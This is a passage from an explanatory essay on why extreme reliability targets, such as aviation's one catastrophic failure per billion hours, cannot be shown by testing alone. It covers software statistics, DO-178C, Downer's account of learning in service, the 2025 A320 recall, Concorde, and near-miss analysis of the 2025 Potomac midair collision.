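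Even a good system can easily fail such a test. A system that just meets the limit, averaging one failure per billion hours, has only a 5 percent chance of running 3 billion hours without one. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 58 times lower than the limit. If one failure occurs, the required operating time rises from 3 billion to 4.7 billion hours.

### Testing before anyone flies

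Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a laboratory test would take. They assumed a system that fails on average once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once in 10 billion hours.

| Copies on test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant computers are expensive, so budgets rarely allow testing more than ten copies. One failure is too little evidence to judge a system. A test that stops at the first failure and wrongly rejects only 5 percent of systems that meet the requirement would still accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1 percent, but the test would then take 342 years on average, even with 10,000 copies.

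Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days on average to produce the first failure. At one input an hour, it would take 32 years. The exception doesn't cover flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

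### Why debugging records do not help enough

Programmers see many failures before they release a program, and reliability growth models use those failures to predict how the program will improve. Butler and Finelli applied one of these models to an experiment in which a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. Each fix cut the failure rate about fourfold. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the last fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

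These figures are optimistic, because they assume that a trend seen over six fixes continues while the failure rate falls by a further factor of almost 300 billion. But Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. In one military-style command and control system, the expected time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. Raising it to 1,054 seconds took 74,364 seconds of testing, so increasing the expected time less than fourfold required almost twelve times as much testing. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

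The last fix may also have introduced a new fault, so for safety-critical software, Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the repair.

### Starting from ignorance

Littlewood and Strigini calculated the chance that a system will keep working, given its record so far. They used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate (the prior) and updates it with the evidence. To represent ignorance, they treated every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. After T hours without a failure, each rate λ has a weight proportional to exp(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, exp(−λt), over those weights gives:

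P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the result is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Its chance of running for another million failure-free hours is only about 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because an assessor usually knows something about how the system was built.

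But a short test adds little to what the assessor already believes. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have put that chance at 46 percent before the test.

Outside software, engineers can often justify strong prior beliefs by building a bridge or a machine to withstand more stress than it will meet, or by making small changes to a design with a long record. They have less basis for such beliefs about software, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much of some measurable stress.

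A developer's past success is another possible source of confidence. If n earlier projects all met the requirement, an assessor who started with no knowledge of the developer's success rate would estimate a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will meet it too. Ten successes give 92 percent, and 99.9 percent requires 998 successes. The formula assumes that the projects are alike, but no accepted measure of similarity exists for software. Littlewood and Strigini expected that combining good development records with failure-free testing would help, but not enough to reach aviation's limit.

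### Why aviation gives software a level instead of a failure rate

Aviation avoids the problem by regulating how developers write and check software. The main standard, DO-178C, comes from RTCA, an American aviation standards body. Developers give each program a development assurance level based on how severe the effects of its failure could be. *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* (Rushby, 2013) lists the levels in the previous edition, DO-178B, beside the limits for the corresponding failure conditions.

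| Level | Worst failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 28 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 |

The objectives include documenting the requirements, tracing each one to the code and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. Higher levels also require more independent checking. From level B to level A, the limit becomes a hundred times stricter but the number of objectives rises by only one, so the objectives cannot measure the failure rate. DO-178C warns that a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", because none of the available ways to estimate one was trusted (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

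Engineers who leave software out of their risk calculations, or treat it as perfect, can improve the wrong part. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives an example in which a program and a mechanical part back each other up. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 1 in 100, and a third part, which can cause the accident alone, has a rate of 1 in 100,000. If engineers assume that the program practically never fails, the third part looks like the main danger. But if the program's rate is really 1 in 100 and the failures are independent, the first two parts fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times the third part's rate.

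Following the standard also does not prove that the requirements are right. Daniels and Tudor report that no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C failed to meet its requirements. But software that met its requirements has contributed to several accidents. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs registered weight. The MCAS software that contributed to the 737 MAX crashes also met its requirements.

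### The probability that software has no faults

Rushby, working with Littlewood, argues that assurance work supports a different kind of claim from a failure rate. Checking a program more thoroughly gives people more reason to think it has no dangerous faults at all. They call such software "perfect", meaning that it will never cause a critical failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the chance of failure, so:

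P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Suppose a reactor protection system is allowed to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. If assessors are 90 percent confident that its software is perfect, testers need to show only that, if imperfect, it would fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. This cuts the test from 46,000 demands to 4,600, provided the assessors' doubts about the 90 percent and the 1 in 1,000 are independent.

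Perfection also fits aviation's aim that no catastrophic failure should happen in the life of a fleet. If we are 99 percent confident that a program is perfect, the chance that it never fails critically is at least 99 percent, however many hours the fleet flies. But that confidence is hard to justify. Rushby suggests that the good record of flight software could mean the chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10 million, or that it is about 1 in 10,000 and testing has made even the imperfect programs fairly reliable. He does not know which is true, and checking the smaller number against past projects would take millions of them.

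The method is more practical for a complex system with a very simple backup. Littlewood considers a main system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and a backup with a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two gives a failure probability of at most one in a million. The backup's perfection does not depend on the input, whereas two imperfect programs tend to fail on the same inputs. An assessor's doubts about the two systems can still be linked, for example if both systems rely on the same assumptions about how the reactor behaves.

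A perfect program must also do what safety requires, even where its written requirements are wrong. In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because fuel was not reaching them properly. Both fuel computers had reported faults. The system put the "healthier" one in charge, although that computer could no longer send its commands. The backups stayed off because the system had not classified both computers as failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Rushby uses the software as an example of a program that was correct, in that it met its written requirements, but not perfect.

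### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may be able to defend a few beliefs about a program but not a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from those few beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the method updates every complete prior consistent with those beliefs, using the operating record, and takes the least favourable answer. The conservative bound in the previous section was an early example of this method.

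The table shows the results of this method for a program that has run for T hours without a failure. The assessor states only a probability that the program has no faults. For comparison, the first row shows the result when the assessor starts from ignorance.

| Belief beforehand that the program has no faults | Chance of another T hours without failure | Chance of another 10T hours |
|---|---|---|
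| Ignorance, as above | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% | at least 97% | at least 93% |

The operating record is the same in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from the initial belief. That belief needs evidence of its own, such as a proof or the record of very similar programs.

The table also assumes that the failure probability stays constant and that each hour is independent of the others. Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from independence can have a large effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, if the initial evidence is weak, a longer run of successes can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence, because the successes might be so alike that they would have occurred even if the program were unreliable. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian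 Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), however, gives conditions under which doubts about independence barely change the answer.

The records must also contain enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a driverless car that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening without need. If the log records a failure but not which kind, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

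### Formal proof and very fast testing

Formal proof uses mathematics to show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Daniels and Tudor prefer it to statistical estimates. They cite a 2018 trial with 48 errors planted in designs for six car functions. Human reviewers and two software tools each found all 48. The tool based on formal methods also found a 49th error that nobody had planted, and worked 60 to 80 percent faster. Tudor's company made that tool, and the trial did not test how often a proof is wrong.

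Nobody seems to know how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that the industry did not collect these figures. A wrong proof gives no indication of the true failure rate. Even a valid proof cannot show that the specification is safe, and Rushby traces every aircraft incident caused by software to flawed requirements. Formal methods can reveal contradictions and gaps in requirements, but complete and consistent requirements can still describe a dangerous aircraft.

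For some small programs, testers can try every input. Ashmore and his colleagues ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals has 134 million possible input combinations, which a 32-core computer could check at that speed in about four hours. If a program has too many possible inputs to try them all, 4.6 million random tests without a failure would support, with 99 percent confidence, a failure probability below one in a million per use. Those tests would take about eight minutes on the same computer. The program must not carry information over from one use to the next, and testers need the right hardware, a realistic mix of inputs and an automatic way to recognize wrong answers.

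Ashmore doubts that the method extends to software that runs continuously, because supporting a failure probability below one in a million per hour would take 4.6 million hours of testing. Faster computers have weakened that objection. If each input to a flight control program were an independent trial, as Butler and Finelli assume, about 16,000 cores at Ashmore's speed could run enough tests in a year to support a limit of one in a billion per hour. But flight software remembers earlier inputs, so a realistic test has to reproduce long sequences of inputs from a flight. Testers would also need a trustworthy way to check about 170 trillion answers. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that as testing becomes cheaper, the accuracy of the test equipment and the program that checks the answers matters more.

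### Does the past resemble the future?

Every estimate from testing or past operation assumes that future use will resemble past use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a typical client who has logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it in a safety-critical product. The rule of three would give an upper limit of about one failure in 33 million hours. They reject this calculation unless the operating system will receive an identical mix of inputs in the new product and the logs would have caught every failure.

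A single unfamiliar input can break the system. Some programs have a maintenance mode that stops their normal function, and a new user might trigger it with a combination of inputs that never appeared in the old records. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe developers who were sure their software did not depend on GPS. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

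Combining hours from many copies can hide the same problem. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. A thousand copies would accumulate 35 million failure-free hours, enough to claim a failure rate of at most one in about 12 million hours, and then all fail on the same day.

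Daniels and Tudor conclude that the usual statistical models are unsuitable for most software, though they accept them for some simple programs without memory. Their examples show how easily the models' assumptions can fail, but not that the calculation is wrong where the assumptions hold. A record that included several leap years would have revealed the fault in their leap-year example.

Software updates cause a similar problem because they can add faults. If the 1,000-aircraft fleet receives new software every year, each version is in use for only 3 million hours. If evidence from earlier versions doesn't count, that supports a limit of one failure in a million hours, a thousand times weaker than aviation's. Salako and Muhammad cite recent methods that carry over some of the earlier evidence, but the assessor must first have reason to believe that the update has not made the software worse.

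## Why are airliners so safe if their safety cannot be proved in advance?

Airliners are safe largely because the industry has spent decades finding and correcting faults that its tests and calculations missed. Downer (2024) gives this explanation in *Rational Accidents* for what he calls the aviation paradox. He argues that because engineering tests and models never match the real world closely enough, it should be impossible to make modern jetliners as reliable as they are.

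To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers must anticipate every combination of weather, wear and inputs that could make it fail about that often. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they must anticipate events ten times rarer, and so on. Downer explains in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that as the target gets stricter, the calculations become more likely to rest on a false belief that nobody thought to test. He calls the resulting failures "rational accidents" (previously "epistemic accidents") because it is rational to expect them.

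Downer says the critical systems of jetliners average more than a billion hours between failures. Like the certification limit, that figure can hold only for each system separately. Boeing's data include five fatal system, component and engine failures from 2016 to 2025. Even if the fleet had flown as many hours in each of those years as it did in 2025, that would be one failure per 157 million hours. But the paradox remains, because confirming even this lower figure before service would take about 470 million test hours without a failure.

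### How experience removes faults

In Downer's account, engineers first calculate and measure everything they realistically can. They then investigate failures and close calls to find what the tests and models missed, and correct the design. For this to work, companies must pay for the investigations and accept findings of fault. They must also keep new designs close to old ones, even when a new material or layout could bring a commercial advantage, because lessons from one design apply to the next only if the two are similar.

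A rare fault appears sooner in a larger fleet. The Airbus A320 family has more than 11,300 aircraft, according to the Greek news site reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*. At 3,000 hours each, they fly about 34 million hours a year. Concorde had only 13 operational aircraft when one crashed in 2000, according to the Australian news site Crikey. Even on the generous assumption that each made two flights of three and a half hours every day, the fleet would have flown about 33,000 hours a year.

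| How often a fault shows itself | Average wait in the A320 family | Average wait in the Concorde fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 hours | 1 day | 3 years |
| Once in 10 million hours | 3.5 months | 300 years |
| Once in a billion hours | 30 years | 30,000 years |

A simple model shows how much safer this can make a design. Suppose a design has N hidden faults, and engineers remove each one the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at rate λ is still present after T hours with probability exp(−λT), so it adds λ × exp(−λT) to the expected failure rate. Engineers have probably removed the frequent faults by then, and the rarest hardly matter. The worst case is a fault with λ = 1/T, which adds 1/(2.72 × T). For all the faults together:

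remaining failure rate ≤ N / (2.72 × T)

If an aircraft type has 100 hidden faults and one failure in 100 destroys the aircraft, then after ten years of flying by today's A320 family, the remaining rate is at most about 110 failures, or about one loss, per billion hours. After Concorde's 24 years of flights, the limit is about 460 losses per billion hours. The number of faults and the share of failures that destroy the aircraft are invented, but the ratio between the two fleets' limits depends only on the hours they flew.

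The model optimistically assumes that engineers understand every failure immediately and never add a fault while fixing one. A major redesign adds faults that flight experience has not yet had a chance to reveal, which is why Downer emphasizes small changes so strongly.

### Concorde's record

Concorde, whose certification produced the one-in-a-billion limit, flew passengers from 1976 without a fatal accident until 25 July 2000. That day, an Air France Concorde crashed shortly after takeoff from Paris, killing everyone on board. An 18-inch strip of titanium on the runway had set off a chain of failures, according to Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture*.

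Crikey notes that people called Concorde the world's safest jet until the crash and the least safe jet after it. Both labels rested on very little flying. On the same generous assumption, the fleet made about 228,000 flights in 24 years. With no fatal accidents, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of one fatal accident per 76,000 flights, about 74 times the IATA average for 2021 to 2025, so the clean record was compatible with a very dangerous aircraft.

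One accident in 228,000 flights is 4.4 per million, about 15 times IATA's average for 2012 to 2016. The actual Concorde fleet made fewer flights, so its observed rate was higher, although other airliners also crashed more often in Concorde's time. But a single accident is weak evidence, because even in 228,000 flights it would be compatible with any true rate from about 0.1 to 24 per million.

Crikey suggests that reporting accidents per million flights, as Airbus proposed, would prevent such reversals. That rate would not have helped here, because it is zero for any fleet without an accident, however few flights it has made. An upper bound on the rate would have shown how weak the evidence was.

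Concorde supports Downer's point about exposure, but there had been warnings even in its small fleet. Tyres burst during takeoff four times between 1979 and 1981, according to Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor*. In the 2000 crash, a metal strip burst a tyre, and a piece of rubber hit the wing and ruptured a fuel tank. The industry had therefore seen the first step of the accident about 20 years earlier, and any changes it made afterwards were not enough to prevent the crash.

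### Corrections after certification

Regulators keep control over a design after they certify it. Manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures and defects. If regulators find an unsafe condition, they can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect the aircraft, modify it, or restrict its use. In serious cases they can ground the whole fleet, as they did with the 787 in 2013.

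Many of these investigations concern faults that have not caused an accident. The FAA is looking into a software fault in some 737 MAX jets that could disengage an automated flight guidance system during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*.

The largest recent correction followed an incident on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people were injured, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. The crew diverted to Tampa.

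On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to change the software on affected jets before their next routine flight. In a statement quoted in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025), Airbus blamed intense solar radiation, which it said could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The fault was in the elevator and aileron computer, which turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Thales, which makes the computer, told reporters that the computer met Airbus' specification and that Thales was not responsible for the software.

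The recall covered about 6,000 jets, half the A320 family. For most of them, mechanics only had to load an earlier version of the software from a portable device, which took two or three hours. Some older jets needed a new computer. TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw* reports that airlines were returning to normal by the following Monday. Its sources described the link between radiation and the JetBlue incident as possible but unproven.

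Airbus corrected thousands of aircraft after one nonfatal incident, without waiting for proof of the cause. This is the process Downer describes, and it was much more cautious than the FAA's decision to let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. Airbus also had the advantage of a previous version of the software that airlines already trusted, which Boeing lacked.

The case also shows the limits of learning in service. The affected jets kept carrying passengers during the 29 days between the incident and the alert, and flew about 1.4 million hours in total, assuming 3,000 hours a year each. The remedy suggests that a software update had introduced the weakness, so even a small change to a familiar design can put a new fault in thousands of aircraft.

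Airbus didn't have a complete, current record of which jets used which version, according to TRT World. Its first alert contained no serial numbers, and engineers spent a day identifying the affected aircraft. An analyst who counts the A320 family as 11,300 copies of one design would also fail to distinguish the jets with this weakness, only about half of the total, from the rest.

### Do calculations before service still help?

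Downer calls analysis and oversight "undoubtedly vital", but says they stop being useful long before they can deliver the reliability of a jetliner. The FAA similarly treats calculated probabilities as support for engineering judgment. Downer and the FAA differ mainly on how much the formal process explains. Downer thinks the process makes decisions that depend on judgment look as if rules had settled them. For example, regulators can require closer scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but they cannot define exactly what counts as light.

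The formal process probably contributes more than Downer's account suggests, because it affects how harmful a fault is when it first appears. The rules forbid catastrophic single failures, so an aircraft should still be able to land after one part breaks. Investigators can then examine the part and question the crew, and manufacturers can correct the design without a crash. In the model above, making a failure ten times less likely to destroy the aircraft reduces losses as much as ten times the flying experience would.

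Listing the fatal combinations of failures in a fault tree serves the same purpose, even if the probabilities are wrong. Boeing skipped part of this work for MCAS, so the industry learned of the mistake from a crash.

### New features in familiar designs

The National Academy of Engineering wrote in *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) that designers must decide how much risk to take with new technologies based only on what they know at the time. Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that accidents caused by false beliefs are more likely in highly innovative systems.

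The 787's batteries and the MAX's MCAS both fit this argument. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft with a service record going back to the 1960s, but that record included no experience with MCAS.

The safety of composite airliners is harder for Downer to explain. Designers of metal aircraft learned through trial and error and preserved the lessons in rules of thumb, but very little of this knowledge applies to composites, according to *Composite Structures, Design, Safety and Innovation*. Yet the 787, whose wings and fuselage are mostly carbon-fibre composite, entered service in 2011 and had no fatal accident until the still unexplained Air India crash in 2025.

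One possible answer is that composites were not really new by then. Engineers had been working on replacing metal structures with them since the 1960s, and had used them in smaller parts of earlier airliners. If so, a company can make a large change safely by introducing it in stages. But this answer makes the theory harder to test, since anyone can call a change small after it succeeds.

### The door plug and the incentive to be safe

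Downer's explanation depends on manufacturers choosing safety over savings when the rules do not force them to. In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused door opening, broke away from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as the plane climbed out of Portland. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the plug were empty. Investigators later confirmed that the bolts meant to secure it were missing.

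Downer finds this more worrying than a failure with an obscure cause. Securing bolts doesn't require understanding events that happen once in a billion hours, and ordinary checks should catch the mistake. He sees it, the MAX crashes and the problems with Boeing's Starliner spacecraft as signs that the company has become less willing to make expensive decisions whose benefits nobody can measure. He expects the effects of such decisions to build up slowly.

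That delay weakens the incentive, because a manager who cuts inspections saves money this year, while any resulting accident may come after the manager has left. A crash is expensive for the company, but the expense may come too late to change the manager's decision.

The evidence for a general decline is thin, and Downer warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples. IATA's accident rate is lower than it was a decade ago, but because of the delay he describes, this does not rule out a decline. Production defects also affect Airbus aircraft. Ostrower (2026), in *New A321neo quality defect adds pressure to Airbus delivery schedule*, reports a defect in roughly 500 aircraft, some of them already in service. Investigators are looking at a problem at an outside coatings firm, according to KSL's *Airbus probes A321neo flaw as repair plan eases disruption*.

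The incentive argument can also fit any accident record if its supporters treat safe aircraft as evidence that incentives work and unsafe ones as evidence that a company has lost its culture. A better test would measure spending on inspections, design changes and staff before any accident, and check whether it predicts later failures.

### What another industry would need

Downer concludes that other industries can copy much less of aviation's record than its formal methods suggest, and he doubts the claimed reliability of nuclear reactors and other technologies that lack its experience. An industry that wanted the same record would need:

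- many copies of one design, with enough use to reveal rare faults;
- failures that people notice, and records that let investigators work out the cause;
- investigators who can publish findings that embarrass companies and regulators;
- designs that change slowly, with a record of exactly what each copy contains;
- the power to correct or stop every copy quickly;
- owners who lose more from a disaster than they save by risking one.

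It would also need a public willing to accept accidents while it learned. Downer notes in a book review for the LSE Business Review that in 1929 there was roughly one fatal commercial accident for every million miles flown. At that rate, larger jets would have had more than 30,000 fatal accidents in 2025, assuming they average 400 miles an hour. Boeing counted three. Early airliners carried few people, so the industry could learn from crashes that each killed relatively few. An industry whose first serious failure could kill thousands cannot learn with so few deaths.

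## Can near misses predict the next disaster?

Near misses can predict how often a disaster will happen if they arise in the same way as the disaster and somebody records nearly all of them. Otherwise, they can reveal a danger but not how soon it will cause deaths. Two American crashes in 2025 killed a total of 82 people, and both followed years of recorded warnings.

A precursor is a near miss or lesser failure that could have become an accident. Precursors are often common enough to count where accidents are not, so an analyst can estimate:

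accident rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes an accident

If an airport has 20 close calls a year and 1 in 10,000 close calls ends in a collision, it can expect an average of one collision every 500 years. A few years of records are enough to estimate how often close calls happen, but the fraction that end in a collision is much harder to estimate because the records usually contain no collisions.

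### Heinrich's ratio

Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, proposed a fixed ratio in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce deaths in proportion. Nobody has been able to check Heinrich's original files. In 1969, Frank Bird studied about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and got a different ratio, with 600 near misses and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury.

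A single ratio of minor to major accidents fails to predict major accidents when the two have different causes. Suppose a factory has 1,000 hand-tool injuries a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being fatal, and two gas leaks a year, each with a 1 in 20 chance of killing someone. The expected number of deaths a year is 0.01 from tools and 0.1 from gas. Halving the tool injuries would nearly halve the number of incidents but reduce expected deaths by only about 5 percent.

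BP made this mistake before the explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, found that the company had taken its falling injury rate as a sign that its processes were safe. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found that large American airlines with more nonfatal incidents in the 1990s tended to have slightly lower passenger death rates. If the ratio of incidents to fatal crashes were fixed, those airlines would be expected to have higher death rates. There were too few fatal crashes to show that incidents are a good sign.

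Heinrich's ratio described *similar* accidents, but people later applied it more broadly. Falls on one staircase, for example, might well have a stable ratio of bruises to broken hips.

### Collision-risk models

Engineers can calculate the chance that two aircraft that lose separation over an ocean will collide. The British researcher P. G. Reich published the standard method in 1966, when airlines wanted to fly closer together over the North Atlantic, beyond the range of radar. He treated each aircraft as a box and counted a collision when two boxes overlapped lengthwise, sideways and vertically at the same moment.

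ICAO's usual target for such airspace is at most 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from the loss of separation in each of those three directions. A simplified calculation for sideways separation, with invented numbers, has three steps:

1. An aircraft meets one oncoming aircraft an hour on the neighbouring track, at the same assigned height.
2. In one meeting in a million, one of the two has strayed onto the other's track, for example because its crew entered the wrong position.
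3. They are then close enough to hit sideways with a chance of 1 in 100, and vertically with a chance of 1 in 2.

1 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 5 in a billion per flight hour

Without waiting for a collision, controllers can count traffic and straying aircraft, and engineers can measure how accurately aircraft hold their height and track.

Better navigation should make straying rarer, but it also makes each case more dangerous, which a count of errors would not show. If satellite navigation keeps aircraft so close to the middle of a track that the model's 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 2, the risk rises to 250 in a billion, fifty times the target. ICAO therefore lets pilots on many ocean routes fly a mile or two to the right of the track.

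These calculations suit flights over oceans, where aircraft fly long, straight paths and rarely manoeuvre around each other. Near an airport, pilots and controllers constantly act to prevent collisions, so a calculation based only on geometry can be badly wrong.

### Extreme value theory

Another method estimates the missing chance from how bad the recorded near misses were. Extreme value theory is the mathematics of unusually large values. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which the largest values exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves:

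P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the typical size of an excess, and ξ describes how quickly large excesses become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, excesses have an upper limit.

Suppose cameras at a road junction measure the time between one car leaving a crossing point and another reaching it. A gap of zero is a crash. In one week, the cameras record 50 gaps shorter than a second, a rate of 2,600 a year. Suppose also that σ is 0.1 seconds. A crash is one second below the one-second threshold, so y is 1 second.

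| ξ | Chance that a gap under one second is a crash | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | Never |
| −0.05 | 1 in a million | One in 400 years |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | One in 8.5 years |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | One in 15 months |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 a year |

With only 50 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so one week of video is too little to distinguish between these rows. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 2,500 near misses, or nearly a year of recording.

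In 2006, Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko used the method to estimate right-angle crashes at 12 signalized intersections from short video recordings. At seven of them, the estimate fell within the confidence interval from crash records. They calculated that three to six weeks of video would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash counts. That would greatly shorten data collection, but the match with crash records was mixed, and longer recordings would not correct any wrong assumptions in the method.

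This extrapolation assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. If most short gaps come from drivers who see the other car and choose to pass close to it, those gaps are of little use for predicting crashes caused by drivers who run a red light without looking. Forecasts of rare AI outputs use the same kind of extrapolation.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River. Helicopters on that part of the route were supposed to stay below 200 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. But according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), even a helicopter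 at 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach.

Several organizations had recorded warnings:

| Record | Contents | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS, a data-sharing programme of the FAA and the industry |
| Cockpit orders to climb or descend to avoid a collision | 78 caused by helicopters, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
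| Automatic risk screening of radar data | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA's air traffic organization and ASIAS |
| Flight-path analysis | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA's air traffic organization |
| Army near-miss reports | None near the airport | The Army |

The 15,214 encounters happened during 944,179 airline takeoffs and landings. In 85 of the encounters, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The NTSB reports this as 0.004 percent of operations, but its own counts give 0.009 percent.

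A rough version of Reich's geometry could have turned these numbers into a prediction. It assumes that aircraft collide if their centres come within about 65 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically, and that miss distances in the closest group are evenly spread within its limits of 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically. The chance of a collision in that group is then 65/1,500 × 20/200, or about 1 in 230.

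| Encounters within | Number in 39 months | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | 15,214 | 8 |
| 600 feet and 400 feet | 210 | 1.1 |
| 1,500 feet and 200 feet | 85 | 0.4 |

The estimate from the widest group is absurdly high. It implies eight collisions in those 39 months, but none happened, and the chance of that would have been about 1 in 3,000. Pilots and controllers usually keep aircraft apart, so passes at a mile greatly overstate the risk. The closer groups imply one collision every three to nine years, which is more plausible, although these estimates still leave out last-second avoidance and the planned difference in height. The calculation could not have predicted that the real collision would come 29 days after the data ended, but even one collision in 90 years should have been unacceptable.

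### Why nobody moved the route

The FAA had enough data to see the danger but did not analyse it for that purpose. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) describes how staff reviewed the automatic risk reports mainly for broken rules. The system produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA classed none of them as a near midair collision. The FAA used the flight-path analysis mostly to study efficiency.

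One commonly used measure even made the airport look safe. Collision-avoidance systems ordered pilots to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights there, compared with a national average of 21.7. But these systems do not give such orders below 900 feet, so they gave none where jets about to land came closest to helicopters. Because of this limit, the risk that ASIAS analysts did notice was farther along the river.

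The Army did not collect flight data to monitor safety, and helicopter pilots often didn't know they had triggered an alert in an airliner. When one helicopter operator learned of its involvement, it changed its procedures. The FAA later found that 49 percent of helicopter flights on the relevant part of the route had exceeded the height limit at least once.

Controllers at the airport had recognized the hazard without any of these statistics. Homendy reports that their working group proposed moving or removing the route after a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013. Managers did not adopt the proposal, and the group's members recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground.

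The NTSB listed the route's position among the causes, along with the FAA's failures to review the route and to act on recommendations. The FAA removed that section of the route six weeks after the crash. But its old records had been hard to compare with those for other airports because there was no standard definition of how close was too close. Many encounters were also routine flights in which one pilot had agreed to watch for and avoid the other aircraft. The NTSB has asked the FAA for an objective definition and a public database.

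### The broken bearings on the MD-11

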